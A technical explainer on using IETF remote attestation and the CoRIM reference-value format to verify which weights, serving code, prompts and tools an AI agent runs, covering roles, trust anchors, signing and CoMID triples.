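# IETF Remote Attestation Manifests (CoRIM) Applied to AI Models and Agents

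## Remote attestation and the parts of an AI workload

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, what software it is running. The first computer measures its software, signs the measurements with a key that its hardware protects, and sends them to the second. The second computer can use the measurements only if it knows what values to expect, so somebody has to publish those values. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has a working group on remote attestation called RATS. The group's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published as RFC 9334 in January 2023, names the parties to an attestation and the messages between them. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in November 2026, specifies the group's format for the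 expected values, known as CoRIM. The format was developed around hardware, firmware and ordinary software. An AI service also depends on model weights and written instructions, which don't fit neatly into any of those categories.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent on another firm's servers to check its payroll records for errors. The contract names the model, bars the operator from keeping data, and lists the tools the agent may use. The company sees only a web address and the text that comes back. It cannot tell whether the operator loaded the named model or a cheaper one, whether an intruder has altered the serving software, or whether someone has added to the agent's instructions.

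Ordinary encryption does not help much here. As Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, it protects records on disk and on the network, but the server has to decrypt them before the model can read them, and they sit in memory as plain text during processing. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the security firm Dragos seeded prompts with two million decoy secrets and uncovered months of prompt theft. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many model hosts, responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). That status had recorded a promise, whereas attestation would let a customer check, before sending any data, at least which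 software is going to receive it.

### Digests, signatures, measurements and TEEs

A digest is the fixed-length output of a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 32 bytes, whether the input is a line of settings or a 140 GB weight file. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. Two parties can therefore compare 32 bytes to tell whether they hold the same file, but the comparison doesn't show whether the file is any good.

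A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message.

A measurement is a recorded value that describes a component, usually a digest of its bytes. Machines often fold many measurements into one. Starting from M₀ = 0, the machine computes

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

for each component cᵢ as it loads, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order of loading. The price of this economy is that a mismatch reveals only that something in the chain changed, unless the machine also hands over a log of the individual digests.

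A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine. The host's operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) cannot read its contents or change them unnoticed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA as prominent implementations. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example on phones, and notes that cloud providers sell TEEs as "confidential computing". Attestation relies on a signing key held by the processor, with a certificate that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. As long as the key has stayed secret, a report signed with it comes from that manufacturer's genuine hardware.

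AI services have only begun to offer this. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its single-tenant inference product. *Beyond Training* (2026), from the same month, found that Google Cloud and AWS rent out TEEs but do not expose them through their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference. Then, on 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of "Private Inference" with a small group of customers, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

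### Roles and messages

The RATS architecture defines seven roles by what each one produces and consumes. One organisation can hold several roles. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) updates the architecture by refining some of the definitions, and it takes precedence where the two texts differ. The IETF has approved it but has not yet made the formal announcement.

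The attester is the system that reports on its own state. In the payroll case, it is the machine or machines that run the agent. Its report, called evidence, is a set of claims about what the machine is and what it has loaded. Each claim is usually a name and a value. Inside the attester, an attesting environment collects and signs claims about a target environment. The two must be isolated in some way, or the target could forge evidence about itself.

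Most machines have several such environments in layers. In an example from RFC 9334, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application. Some servers also have a separate processor that signs its own report, as some GPUs do. The RFC calls such a server a composite device, in which one lead attester collects the reports of the others.

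The verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision, in this case whether to release the payroll records. The relying party here is the company, or more exactly the gateway program its data leaves through.

Two further roles supply information the verifier needs. The reference value provider publishes reference values, which describe acceptable or unacceptable states, such as a set of four permitted firmware digests or a range of permitted version numbers. The endorser issues endorsements, which are signed statements about the attester that its own evidence does not contain. The standard example is a chip manufacturer's certificate for a signing key. Thaler and colleagues classify the messages as describing either "actual state" or "reference state". Evidence and endorsements describe the attester's actual state, so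 each claim has a single value, whereas reference values can list several permitted or forbidden values for the same claim. The hardware at the bottom of the stack requires endorsements because no lower layer exists to measure it.

The people in the last two roles set the rules. The verifier owner writes the appraisal policy for evidence, which governs how the verifier compares claims with reference values and which parties it trusts to make which statements. The relying party owner writes the appraisal policy for attestation results. For instance, a verifier might accept three versions of the serving software, while the company's own policy allows only the newest to access payroll data. The owners decide how comparisons are made, though reference value providers and endorsers may offer suggestions.

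For a laptop or a router, the manufacturer typically acts as both endorser and reference value provider. For an AI service, the candidates for those roles include the chip maker, the model developer, the host and outside auditors.

### From challenge to decision

One of the RFC's use cases fits the payroll company: an attester requests confidential data that the relying party holds. Machine learning appears in a neighbouring use case with the direction reversed. There, a manufacturer releases a secret model to a device only after the device has attested. With a nonce, a random number used once, the exchange runs as follows.

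1. The company's gateway asks the verifier for a nonce. The verifier generates one, notes the time, and the gateway passes the nonce to the agent service.
2. The attesting environment gathers its claims, among them the digest of the serving software and, if the machine records it, the digest of the weights. It adds the nonce, signs the whole and returns it as evidence.
3. The gateway forwards the evidence to the verifier. It does not need to understand the format.
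4. The verifier checks that the signing key leads back to an endorser it trusts, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. It compares the claims with the reference values and applies its owner's policy.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a bare yes or no or a fuller set of claims, and can give it a limited lifetime.
6. The gateway checks the verifier's signature and applies the company's own policy. A relying party treats an attester as non-compliant by default, so the records leave only if the result satisfies that policy.

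After step 6, a dishonest operator could still pass the challenge to a well-kept machine but send the payroll records to a different one. The usual remedy is to include in the evidence a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE, and to encrypt the records with that public key.

The nonce also proves less than it seems to. It shows that the attester signed the claims recently, but the values in them may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues give a check for this in RFC 9334 that needs no synchronised clocks:

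(t_appraisal − t_nonce) + (t_signing − t_measurement) < threshold

The verifier measures the time since it sent the nonce with its own clock, but it depends on the attester for the time between hashing and signing. If the verifier sent the nonce two seconds ago and the server hashed its weights at startup, six days before signing, the claim is six days and two seconds old. A one-hour threshold would reject it. Hashing at startup is still a natural design for large models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses this design, computing the digest of the weights once and reusing it for every inference. A policy that accepts such a digest relies on the TEE to have kept the weights unchanged since they were hashed.

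The exchange above follows the RFC's background-check model, in which the relying party receives the evidence and has a verifier check it. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and can show that result to many relying parties until it expires. A busy service using the passport model doesn't have to produce new evidence for every customer, but its customers rely on an older result.

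### The parts of a workload

Much of what the payroll company wants to know about lies above the operating system. The serving code accepts requests and runs the model. The system prompt gives the agent its standing instructions ("check these records, never send them anywhere"), and tool definitions describe the programs the agent may call and their inputs. A chat template arranges the system prompt, the user's message and any tool results into one text, which the tokenizer splits into numbered pieces. The weights are the learned numbers the model uses to predict the next piece from those before it, and an adapter is a smaller set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. Generation settings, such as the temperature, control how randomly the serving code picks from the predictions.

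The sizes and intervals below are rough, and individual services differ widely.

| Part | Typical size | Who makes it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | A few MB to tens of MB | Chip and board makers, cloud providers | A few times a year |
| Operating system | Hundreds of MB to several GB | Linux distributors, cloud providers | Monthly, sooner for urgent patches |
| GPU driver | Hundreds of MB | GPU maker | Every month or few months |
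| Serving code | Several GB with its libraries | Open-source projects, the host | Weekly to monthly |
| Weight files | Several GB to 1 TB or more | Model developer, sometimes a third party that compresses them | Fixed within a release; new releases every few months |
| Tokenizer | Under 1 MB to tens of MB | Model developer | Rarely, usually with a new model |
| Chat template | A few KB | Model developer, sometimes the host | Occasional corrections after release |
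| Adapters | Tens of MB to a few GB | Host or customer | At each retraining, from days to months |
| System prompt | Under 1 KB to tens of KB | Whoever deploys the agent | Days to weeks; some parts every session |
| Tool definitions | A few KB to hundreds of KB | Tool makers, whoever deploys the agent | With each tool update, sometimes mid-session |
| Generation settings | Under 1 KB | Model developer's defaults, deployer, caller | Possibly every request |

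Weights are much larger than the other parts of the workload. Their size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 140 GB. Computing their digest takes about 70 seconds at 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for one processor core with built-in hash instructions. That delay is acceptable at startup but too long for every request. Weights are otherwise easy to handle, because each release has a definite publisher and its bytes don't change.

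The parts in the bottom rows of the table, by contrast, are quick to hash but can change often. A system prompt may contain today's date or the customer's name, in which case its digest differs from one session to the next and a list of acceptable digests published last month won't include today's. The company cannot ignore these parts just because they are small. Adding one sentence to the system prompt, or one tool that sends email, could make a payroll checker leak data even if the weights stay the same.

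*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a single startup digest to cover the base model and the adapter, and a separate attestation for each inference to bind the system prompt to the model, the inputs and the output. This suits a system whose designers fix both the adapter and the prompt. It would be awkward for a developer who had published only the base model and so could not supply the expected value for the combined digest.

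The makers of these parts pose a separate difficulty. The CoRIM draft says that reference values for a component should ideally come only from the supply-chain actor who knows it best. A single agent may involve eight or ten such actors, and whoever wrote its system prompt has probably never published a reference value.

Even if every part had a published value and every value matched, attestation would support only a narrow claim. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* concludes that the relying party has evidence that the system launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of this evidence depends on the TEE, on how current the reference values are, and on the hardware vendor's attestation infrastructure. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) adds that attestation certifies what software is installed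 but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. It uses proof of execution instead, which ties the signed report to one run of a program with its input and output. The digest of the serving code also doesn't show whether the code logs prompts. Somebody has to read the code to find out, and Kerner reports that Cohere plans to open-source Model Vault's serving stack so that auditors can do so.

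CoRIM describes hardware and firmware modules with CoMID and software components with CoSWID, and it can be extended with new kinds of description. It lists a "file system object" among the things a machine can measure, which covers a weight file. A prompt that the agent's code assembles for each session is harder to place. Which of the eleven parts can a format built for firmware and software describe? When a description matches, what does the company learn about the agent that is about to read its payroll?

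## Who can act as reference value provider and endorser for an AI service

Before anyone can describe the payroll agent in CoRIM, someone has to know what each of its parts should be and be willing to sign for it. The CoRIM draft prefers the party that knows a component best, and says that whoever makes a claim should have the knowledge, expertise or context to make it credible. It leaves the question of who qualifies to the appraisal policy. For firmware this is usually simple, because the company that compiled the code knows its digest and has little to gain from misstating it.

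No one knows better than an AI host which weights are on its machines, but the host may have a reason to misdescribe them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language model services, assumes a host that may cheat to save money. Such a host might replace the promised model with a cheaper one, or run the right model at lower numerical precision than advertised. A customer therefore has to consider what each party stands to gain as well as what it knows.

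### Trust anchors and their limits

In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues treat trust in an endorser as configuration. The verifier stores the endorser's public key or certificate as a trust anchor to check the endorser's signatures. Thaler and colleagues point out that a list of trusted keys is not enough, because a verifier may trust an operating system vendor about the operating system but not about the hardware. The verifier's appraisal policy therefore has to state which endorsers it accepts for each kind of target environment. If the verifier took that information from the evidence, the attester could choose its own endorsers. For example, the payroll company's host could name one of its own subsidiaries as the authority on the weights.

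Under RFC 9334, an endorser or reference value provider may also want to check that it can trust the verifier, if necessary by having the verifier attest, before handing over any values. A firm that regards its system prompt as a trade secret has reason to do this, because prompts can be short and partly predictable, and anyone who holds a prompt's digest can test guesses against it until one matches.

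### The RFC's machine learning use case

RFC 9334 contains one use case about machine learning, in which attestation protects the model's owner. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a model and wants to keep the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". A protected environment in the device attests to a service that the manufacturer runs. If the check succeeds, the service releases the model, or a key that decrypts a copy already on the device. The device is the attester, the manufacturer's service is the relying party, and the device's user receives no assurance.

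The roles are easy to fill in this case. The manufacturer built the device, so it can supply most of the reference values and endorsements itself, and it can run the verifier for its own benefit.

A developer could use the same arrangement to let an outside host run its closed weights, releasing the decryption key only to a TEE with approved serving code. The developer would approve code based on whether it keeps the weights secret, so approved code could still log every prompt, even if the host's customers find the arrangement reassuring.

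In the RFC's neighbouring use case, which fits the payroll company, the relying party is instead the holder of the confidential data. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) describes a similar case in which several organisations pool sensitive data for joint analysis. Before sending any data, each organisation checks that the workload is running the authorised analysis code in a TEE. One server can produce evidence for both the model's owner and the model's users. The owner has the weights and can compute their digest, but the users must get most of the expected values from others.

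### Who knows which digest

The payroll company could obtain its agent in at least three ways. It could write its own instructions and use a third-party host to run an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It could use a closed model through the developer's service. Or it could buy a finished agent from a firm that combines an open-weight model with another company's adapter and runs the result on a cloud host. The table shows who is best placed to know the correct digest of each part.

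| Part | Open model, third-party host | Closed model, developer's service | Fine-tuned model in a bought agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Chip and board makers, cloud provider | Chip and board makers, cloud provider | Chip and board makers, cloud provider |
| Operating system and GPU driver | Linux distributor, GPU maker; host for its own disk image | Linux distributor, GPU maker; developer for its own disk image | Linux distributor, GPU maker; host for its own disk image |
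| Serving code | Open-source project for its releases; host for its own build | Developer | Host or agent builder |
| Weight files | Model developer; whoever compressed them | Developer | Base model's developer; whoever merged in the adapter |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Model developer; host if it edits the template | Developer | Base model's developer; fine-tuner if it changed them |
| Adapter | Usually none | Developer, if it uses one | Fine-tuner |
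| System prompt | Payroll company | Payroll company; developer for any text it adds | Agent builder |
| Tool definitions | Payroll company, tool makers | Payroll company; developer for built-in tools | Agent builder, tool makers |
| Generation settings | Payroll company; host for defaults | Payroll company; developer for defaults | Agent builder |

Hardware is the most settled part of the table. For instance, the IETF draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) is devoted to endorsements for Arm's confidential computing architecture. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record for each inference and maps the RATS roles onto an AI service. The workload inside the TEE is the attester, the user or auditor is the relying party, and the hardware vendor is the endorser, such as Intel for TDX or AWS for Nitro. If AWS also hosted the model, it would be both operator and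 endorser. The mapping names no one to supply reference values for the model, although the model hash in each record is useful only to someone with a known-good value to compare it with.

### An open-weight model at a third-party host

Anyone can find the digest of open weights by downloading the files and hashing them. The developer's signature adds the statement that these exact bytes are the release. If the developer has signed nothing, the payroll company or an auditor can compute the values and act as reference value provider, but it must then trust that the download site served the right files.

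Compression complicates this because a host that converts 16-bit weights to 8 bits produces new files that don't match the developer's digest, even if the host has told its customers about the conversion. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signing both full-precision and compressed weights, which would cover the versions a developer makes itself. An auditor could check a host's own version by repeating the conversion and comparing digests, provided the host publishes its method and the method gives identical bytes each time. Otherwise the company has to trust the host, and *IMMACULATE* considers lower precision as one way a host could cheat.

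The host can also reduce precision without changing the files, by loading the original weights, which match the developer's digest, and having the serving code convert them in memory. Tsyrulnikov notes that the hash identifies the stored files, but the computation that runs may differ numerically. The company therefore needs a trustworthy account of the serving code and its launch settings before it can infer much from the weights' digest about the answers it receives.

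The host knows the digest of its own build of that code, but an outsider can check it only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source and tools always give the same bytes. An auditor could then read the source, rebuild it and publish the resulting digest as a reference value. The auditor could also act as endorser by signing a statement that the code does not store prompts. Thaler and colleagues give a certification body as an example of an endorser.

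In this arrangement, the company has to rely on the chip maker to vouch for the signing key, the developer for the weights, and the auditor or host for the serving code. The company can supply the expected digest of its own system prompt.

### A closed model served by its developer

A developer can publish the digest of secret weights without revealing them. A 32-byte digest cannot contain 140 GB of weights, and nobody can find the weights by guessing, as they might with a short prompt. Publishing the digest does disclose a little, because outsiders can see when the files change and whether two services use the same ones, and anyone with a stolen copy can confirm that it is genuine.

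The company could learn from the digest alone only that the service is using the same weights as last month, or the same weights in Frankfurt as in Ohio. The digest does not reveal the model's size, training or behaviour. It also does not link the weights to a product name because, as Tsyrulnikov observes, the operator chooses the model name in the record and a relying party cannot corroborate it. The developer can link them with a signed reference value, but it can also list several digests under one name. If it approved a full-size model and a cheaper substitute under the same name, both would match.

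Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggest that the evidence for a proprietary model should include an identifier, which the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. An identifier without a digest is weaker, because a developer can replace the weights and keep the identifier.

An outside auditor can link the digest to test results. Suppose the developer lets an auditor hash the weight files at the developer's premises and test the model they contain. The auditor then signs a statement that the model it tested has digest D. When the running service reports D, the company knows that the service is using the files the auditor tested, without having seen them. The company has to trust that the auditor hashed the same files it tested and that its tests were sound.

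*IMMACULATE* gives an auditor another role, which is to test whether a server ran the model it claims to have run. The test uses verifiable computation, a way of checking that a calculation was carried out correctly. The server keeps the model's parameters and architecture hidden from everyone else, including the auditor. The method assumes that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10% of queries, so it is not designed to catch one that substitutes models less often.

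### A fine-tuned model inside another firm's agent

When the company buys a finished agent, knowledge of its components is spread across several parties. The base model's developer can sign for the original weights and tokenizer, the fine-tuner for the adapter, and the agent builder for the system prompt and tool list. The makers of any remote tools can sign for their definitions, though a definition shows how to call a tool, not what its server does with the data.

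Merging creates a part for which neither maker of the original files may have a digest. A common kind of adapter stores two small matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W that it modifies. The serving code can load them separately, or someone can combine them in advance:

W′ = W + BA

leaving out a scaling factor. Nobody can derive the digest of W′ from the digests of W, A and B. A party with all three files can repeat the merge, but different software may round the sums differently and so produce a different digest. The company is therefore better off if the host keeps the adapter separate, or if the fine-tuner does the merge and signs the result.

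The CoRIM draft (Birkholz et al.) defines a "creator" as the original maker of a module and a "maintainer" as an entity that changes it. These labels would suit the base developer and the fine-tuner of a merged model. Naming a company in either role doesn't imply that it agreed to the statement, because the statement's authority comes from the signer by default. Several parties can sign one CoRIM, but each signature covers the entire contents. A base developer that co-signed the agent builder's CoRIM would also be vouching for an adapter it had never examined, so separate CoRIMs better fit the principle of the most knowledgeable party.

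Separate statements don't show that the parts belong together. A host could load an outdated adapter with a new base model, and every digest would still match a value signed by that component's maker. The agent builder is the obvious party to sign for the combination, since it chose and presumably tested the parts. The company must then trust the builder about the selection and each maker about its own component.

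Messous and colleagues divide the evidence itself in a similar way. The platform's owner signs for the TEE, the AI operator for the agent and each model's owner for its model. A lead verifier sends each piece to a specialised verifier with the right trust anchors. If one piece fails, all the evidence is rejected unless the customer's policy allows otherwise. Because the model owners are not present when the host loads their files, the agent's runtime has to check their signatures, and the company still depends on whoever vouches for that runtime.

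### When the operator holds most of the roles

Attestation needs the operator's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) rates TEEs as the most robust defence against model substitution, but says that part of the main barrier is whether providers are willing to offer attestation. The operator runs the attester and may well also supply the reference values and write the verifier's policy. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues allow one entity to hold any combination of roles, but they tell implementers to check that the system still provides the expected security despite the "lack of separation".

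In this arrangement the company loses any independent standard. Let w be the weights the service is running, H the hash function and R the set of permitted digests. The weights pass if

H(w) ∈ R

An operator that controls both w and R can make the verifier report a match for any model. For example, it could load a cheaper model and add that model's digest to R. Even if the chip measured everything correctly, the company still wouldn't know whether it got the model in its contract.

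Some protection remains if the chip maker is independent and its signing keys are secure. The company can store the digest from each session and notice when it changes, or compare it with the digests other customers receive. The company needs to see the digests for this, because the operator could enlarge R and its verifier would still return "yes". Preferably, the company would check the evidence on its own machine against the chip maker's trust anchor. Since the operator cannot find different weights with the same digest, an auditor can also use a stored report to check later whether the files the operator provides are the ones the service reported.

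Comparing measurements with R can also expose an intruder. If someone breaks into a server and replaces the serving code, the code's measurement changes and the new value will not be in R. This works only if the intruder cannot also alter R or the policy, so an operator that keeps the signing key for its reference values on the same servers loses much of the benefit.

Even an independent endorser offers limited protection if its statements reach the verifier through the operator. Suppose an auditor approves a version of the serving code in March and withdraws approval in June after finding a flaw. The operator could keep forwarding the March statement, which still has a valid signature and may not have expired. Thaler and colleagues describe this attack and recommend that the verifier get endorsements from a source it trusts to be up to date, such as the endorser, or check separately for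 revocations.

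## The CoRIM container and the CoMID statements inside it

Each party can vouch for certain parts of the payroll agent, and it has to write its statements about them in a form that any verifier can read. A finished CoRIM is a container, called the CoRIM map, wrapped in a signature that shows who is making the statements. The map holds one or more tags, which contain the statements. The details below follow revision 12 of the draft, which Birkholz and colleagues posted on 1 November 2026.

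CoRIM uses CBOR, a binary counterpart of the text format JSON. Small numbers replace the field names, so "profile" becomes 3 and takes one byte. A numbered marker before a value can indicate its type, such as 506 for a CoMID tag and 505 for a CoSWID tag.

### The CoRIM map

| Number | Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | id | Yes | Text or a UUID (a 16-byte identifier) that distinguishes this CoRIM from the issuer's others |
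| 1 | tags | Yes | One or more CoMID, CoSWID or CoTL tags |
| 2 | dependent-rims | No | Addresses of related manifests or certificates, with optional digests |
| 3 | profile | No | The identifier of the profile that governs the tags |
| 4 | rim-validity | No | An end date and, optionally, a start date |
| 5 | entities | No | Names and roles of the organisations behind the CoRIM |

The dependent-rims field looks useful for an agent with many suppliers. The agent builder could point to the model developer's CoRIM and include its digest, so that a verifier fetches the version the builder intended. The field is only advisory, so a verifier may ignore it. A builder that wants to require a complete set of statements needs a tag list (CoTL).

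The validity period is the time during which the signer undertakes to maintain information about the manifest's status. Expiry does not make the digest of a model release incorrect, but after the end date the signer no longer promises to report problems.

### Signing with COSE

Signed CoRIMs follow COSE, the IETF's standard for signing and encrypting CBOR data. With one signer, the structure is COSE_Sign1, which has a protected header, an unprotected header, a payload and a signature. Leaving aside some details of encoding, the signer computes

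σ = Sign(k, protected header ‖ payload)

where k is its private key. The calculation leaves out the unprotected header, so anyone can edit it unnoticed.

The protected header contains the signature algorithm, the content type and the signer's identity. According to the IETF's minutes (2025) of a November meeting, revision 9 introduced a new preferred place for that identity, a set of claims from the CBOR Web Token standard. The change was meant to make CoRIM work with SCITT, an IETF project for recording signed supply-chain statements in transparency logs. A public log would interest the payroll company because it could reveal that a model developer had signed two different lists of weights for the same release. The older identity field, corim-meta, remains available, but a signer that uses both must put the same name and dates in each.

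The payload is normally the CoRIM map. The signer can instead send the map separately, or sign only its digest and add an address where verifiers can fetch the full map.

In revision 11, from July 2026, Birkholz and colleagues still provided only for COSE_Sign1, which carries a single signature. O'Donoghue (2026), who works for the chip company Qualcomm, had already asked the working group for multiple signatures in *Re: CoRIM signing*, describing a manufacturer with four groups of customers. One group requires ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another requires ML-DSA combined with the older ECDSA. A third cannot process post-quantum signatures yet, and a fourth, made up of some Chinese customers, requires China's SM2 scheme. The manufacturer would have to issue four CoRIMs with identical contents.

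Yogesh Deshpande of Arm, one of the draft's five authors, had first replied that a CoRIM should have a single owner and that other parties could add countersignatures. O'Donoghue objected that a countersignature is like notarisation by someone else, whereas this manufacturer is one owner using several methods.

Revision 12 adds COSE_Sign, which attaches a list of signatures to the same payload. It covers O'Donoghue's case and joint signing by several organisations, such as a chip vendor and the company that builds the device. The creator of the CoRIM must sign it, and others may also sign. Since the signatures do not cover one another, an attacker could delete the ML-DSA signature and leave a valid CoRIM with only ECDSA. A company that wants post-quantum protection therefore has to configure its verifier to require the ML-DSA signature.

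A sender can also transmit a CoRIM unsigned, either inside another signed document or over a secure channel. The verifier then takes the authority from the credential that authenticated the sender, and an entry in the entities field must name the origin. CoRIMs from the same signer can share one signed wrapper, even if they use different profiles. The wrapper format became RFC 9999 in July 2026 (IETF list archive, 2026).

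### CoMID tags and the environments they describe

A CoMID tag must have an identity and at least one triple. It can also state the language of its text fields, the organisations responsible for it and its links to other CoMID tags. The tag's identifier must be a name that nobody else is likely to choose, because verifiers use it as a global key to find and link tags.

Every triple is about an environment, which the environment-map identifies by class, instance, group or some combination of these. A class covers all environments of one kind, such as every server that runs the same inference software. An instance is one particular environment, identified for example by a serial-style number or a digest of a public key unique to that machine. A group is a set of attesters, used for example when the individual machines should stay anonymous.

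A class can have up to five attributes:

- **class-id** is a registered number, a UUID or a string of bytes. Birkholz and colleagues prefer it to the other attributes.
- **vendor** names whoever chose the other values.
- **model** gives the product or generation and requires a vendor.
- **layer** gives a position in a sequence, such as the order in which boot code runs.
- **index** separates identical copies, such as eight GPUs of the same type in one server.

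The evidence must use compatible names for the environment, or the verifier will have nothing to compare. Hardware makers can choose these names when they design a chip. A model developer and a host share no such design, so they would have to agree on names for the weights and the tokenizer.

### Measurements

An environment can contain several measured elements, and each gets a measurement-map with up to three fields. The measurement key, mkey, identifies the element by a registered number, a UUID, an ordinary integer or text. The mval field holds the values and is the only mandatory field. The authorized-by field lists cryptographic keys. When a triple is used to search for existing claims, this field restricts the search to claims made under those keys. An auditor could use it to write an endorsement that applies only if the model developer, and not just the host, has confirmed the digest.

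| Number | Value type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | version | A version string and, optionally, its numbering scheme |
| 1 | svn | A security version number, or the lowest acceptable one |
| 2 | digests | Digests of the element, each with its algorithm |
| 3 | flags | Up to eleven yes-or-no properties, such as debug mode |
| 4 | raw-value | The element's actual bytes, optionally with a mask |
| 5 | raw-value-mask | An obsolete way of giving the mask |
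| 6, 7 | mac-addr, ip-addr | Network addresses |
| 8–11 | serial-number, ueid, uuid, name | Identifiers and names |
| 13 | cryptokeys | Keys that the environment protects |
| 14 | integrity-registers | A group of named elements with their digests |
| 15 | int-range | An integer, or a range of integers |
| 16 | bool | True or false |
| 17, 20 | integer, float | A number; as a condition, also a range or a set |
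| 18, 19 | text, bytes | A string; as a condition, also a set |

The draft requires all the digests in a digests field to describe the same input, each with a different algorithm. A publisher can therefore give both a SHA-256 and a SHA-512 digest of one file. A publisher who approves two builds of the serving code can't list their SHA-256 digests together in the field and must write a separate statement for each build.

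Security version numbers are a way to approve many releases at once. The publisher raises the number only when it fixes a security flaw, and never lowers it. If the fix for a serious flaw arrived with number 7, setting the minimum to 7 approves that release and every later one. Integrity registers suit machines that keep several running measurements, as a TPM (a common security chip) does in its numbered registers.

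A raw value contains the element itself instead of a digest. Its mask selects the bits the verifier should compare, which helps when one number combines several switches and only some matter. A verifier generally cannot interpret a raw value and can only check whether it matches the expected value.

The types numbered 16 to 20 can hold almost any setting, but they don't specify what the value means. A 0.7 under number 20 could be a language model's temperature setting or a voltage. Anyone who uses these types needs a profile that defines what each value measures and in what unit. An agent's settings therefore need such a profile to be useful in a CoRIM, while a file's digest does not.

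### Triples

The term "triple" comes from RDF, a web standard in which each statement links a subject to an object through a stated relationship. A CoMID groups triples into numbered lists, and each list's number determines the relationship.

| Number | Triple | Verifier support | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reference values | Mandatory | This environment should have these measurements |
| 1 | Endorsed values | Mandatory | This environment has these further properties |
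| 2 | Device identity | Optional | This environment holds these identity keys |
| 3 | Attestation key | Optional | This attesting environment holds these keys for signing evidence |
| 4 | Trust dependency | Optional | Trust in this component depends on trust in those |
| 5 | Domain membership | Optional | This larger unit consists of these parts |
| 6 | CoMID-CoSWID link | Optional | Those CoSWID tags contain this environment's expected measurements |
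| 8 | Conditional endorsement series | Optional | The first condition in this list that holds adds its claims |
| 10 | Conditional endorsement | Mandatory | If these conditions hold, these endorsements apply |

"Mandatory" means that every CoRIM verifier's software must be able to process those three kinds. Verifiers should support the others too, but a small device may leave them out. A profile can make an optional triple mandatory or choose not to use a mandatory one.

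A publisher can therefore rely on any conforming verifier to handle plain digests and certificates that depend on them. Support is optional for the link to CoSWID, which is the natural way to attach a list of files, and for attestation keys. A verifier cannot check evidence without the attester's public key, so profiles have to specify how the verifier gets it.

#### The reference values triple

A reference values triple consists of an environment-map and a list of measurements. Suppose the payroll company's host has approved two builds of its serving software. Its triples could look like this in CBOR's readable notation, where text between slashes is a comment and the digests are shortened:

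```
/ reference-triples / 0: [
  [ / first acceptable state /
    { / class / 0: {
        / vendor / 1: "hosting.example",
        / model / 2: "inference-server" } },
    [ { / mkey / 0: "server-image",
        / mval / 1: {
          / version / 0: { 0: "4.2.0" },
          / digests / 2: [["sha-256", h'9f2c...']] } } ]
  ],
  [ / second acceptable state /
    { 0: { 1: "hosting.example",
           2: "inference-server" } },
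    [ { 0: "server-image",
        1: { 0: { 0: "4.2.1" },
             2: [["sha-256", h'41b7...']] } } ]
  ]
]
```

The vendor is a domain name, which keeps other companies from using the same class name by accident. With a full digest, each record is about 110 bytes.

The verifier first looks for evidence about an environment with this vendor and model, then compares the measurements. If the machine reports version 4.2.1 with the second digest, the verifier adds the claim to its appraisal claims set a second time, under the host's authority as reference value provider. Birkholz and colleagues call such a claim "corroborated evidence". If neither record matches, the verifier adds nothing. The machine's own claim stays in the set, and the appraisal policy must determine how to treat it without confirmation.

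Evidence has to match both values in a record. Evidence with the right digest but no version number would fail, so each optional detail a publisher adds makes the record stricter.

The two builds need separate records because each entry in a record's list of measurements must now describe a different element. In revision 10, two entries in one list could mean either two acceptable states of the same element or the states of two different elements. O'Donoghue called this a recipe for interoperability problems, and Deshpande replied that the next revision would fix it. Ranges, minimum version numbers and integrity registers can still cover several states in one record.

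Each record describes only one environment. If part i of a workload has kᵢ acceptable versions, independent reference values for n parts permit

k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

combinations. With nine parts and two approved versions of each, there are 512, and the agent builder may have tested three of them. Reference values triples alone cannot exclude the others. Birkholz and colleagues point authors to conditional endorsements, or to conventions laid down in a profile, for describing the state of a complex device as a whole.

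### Activating and correcting tags

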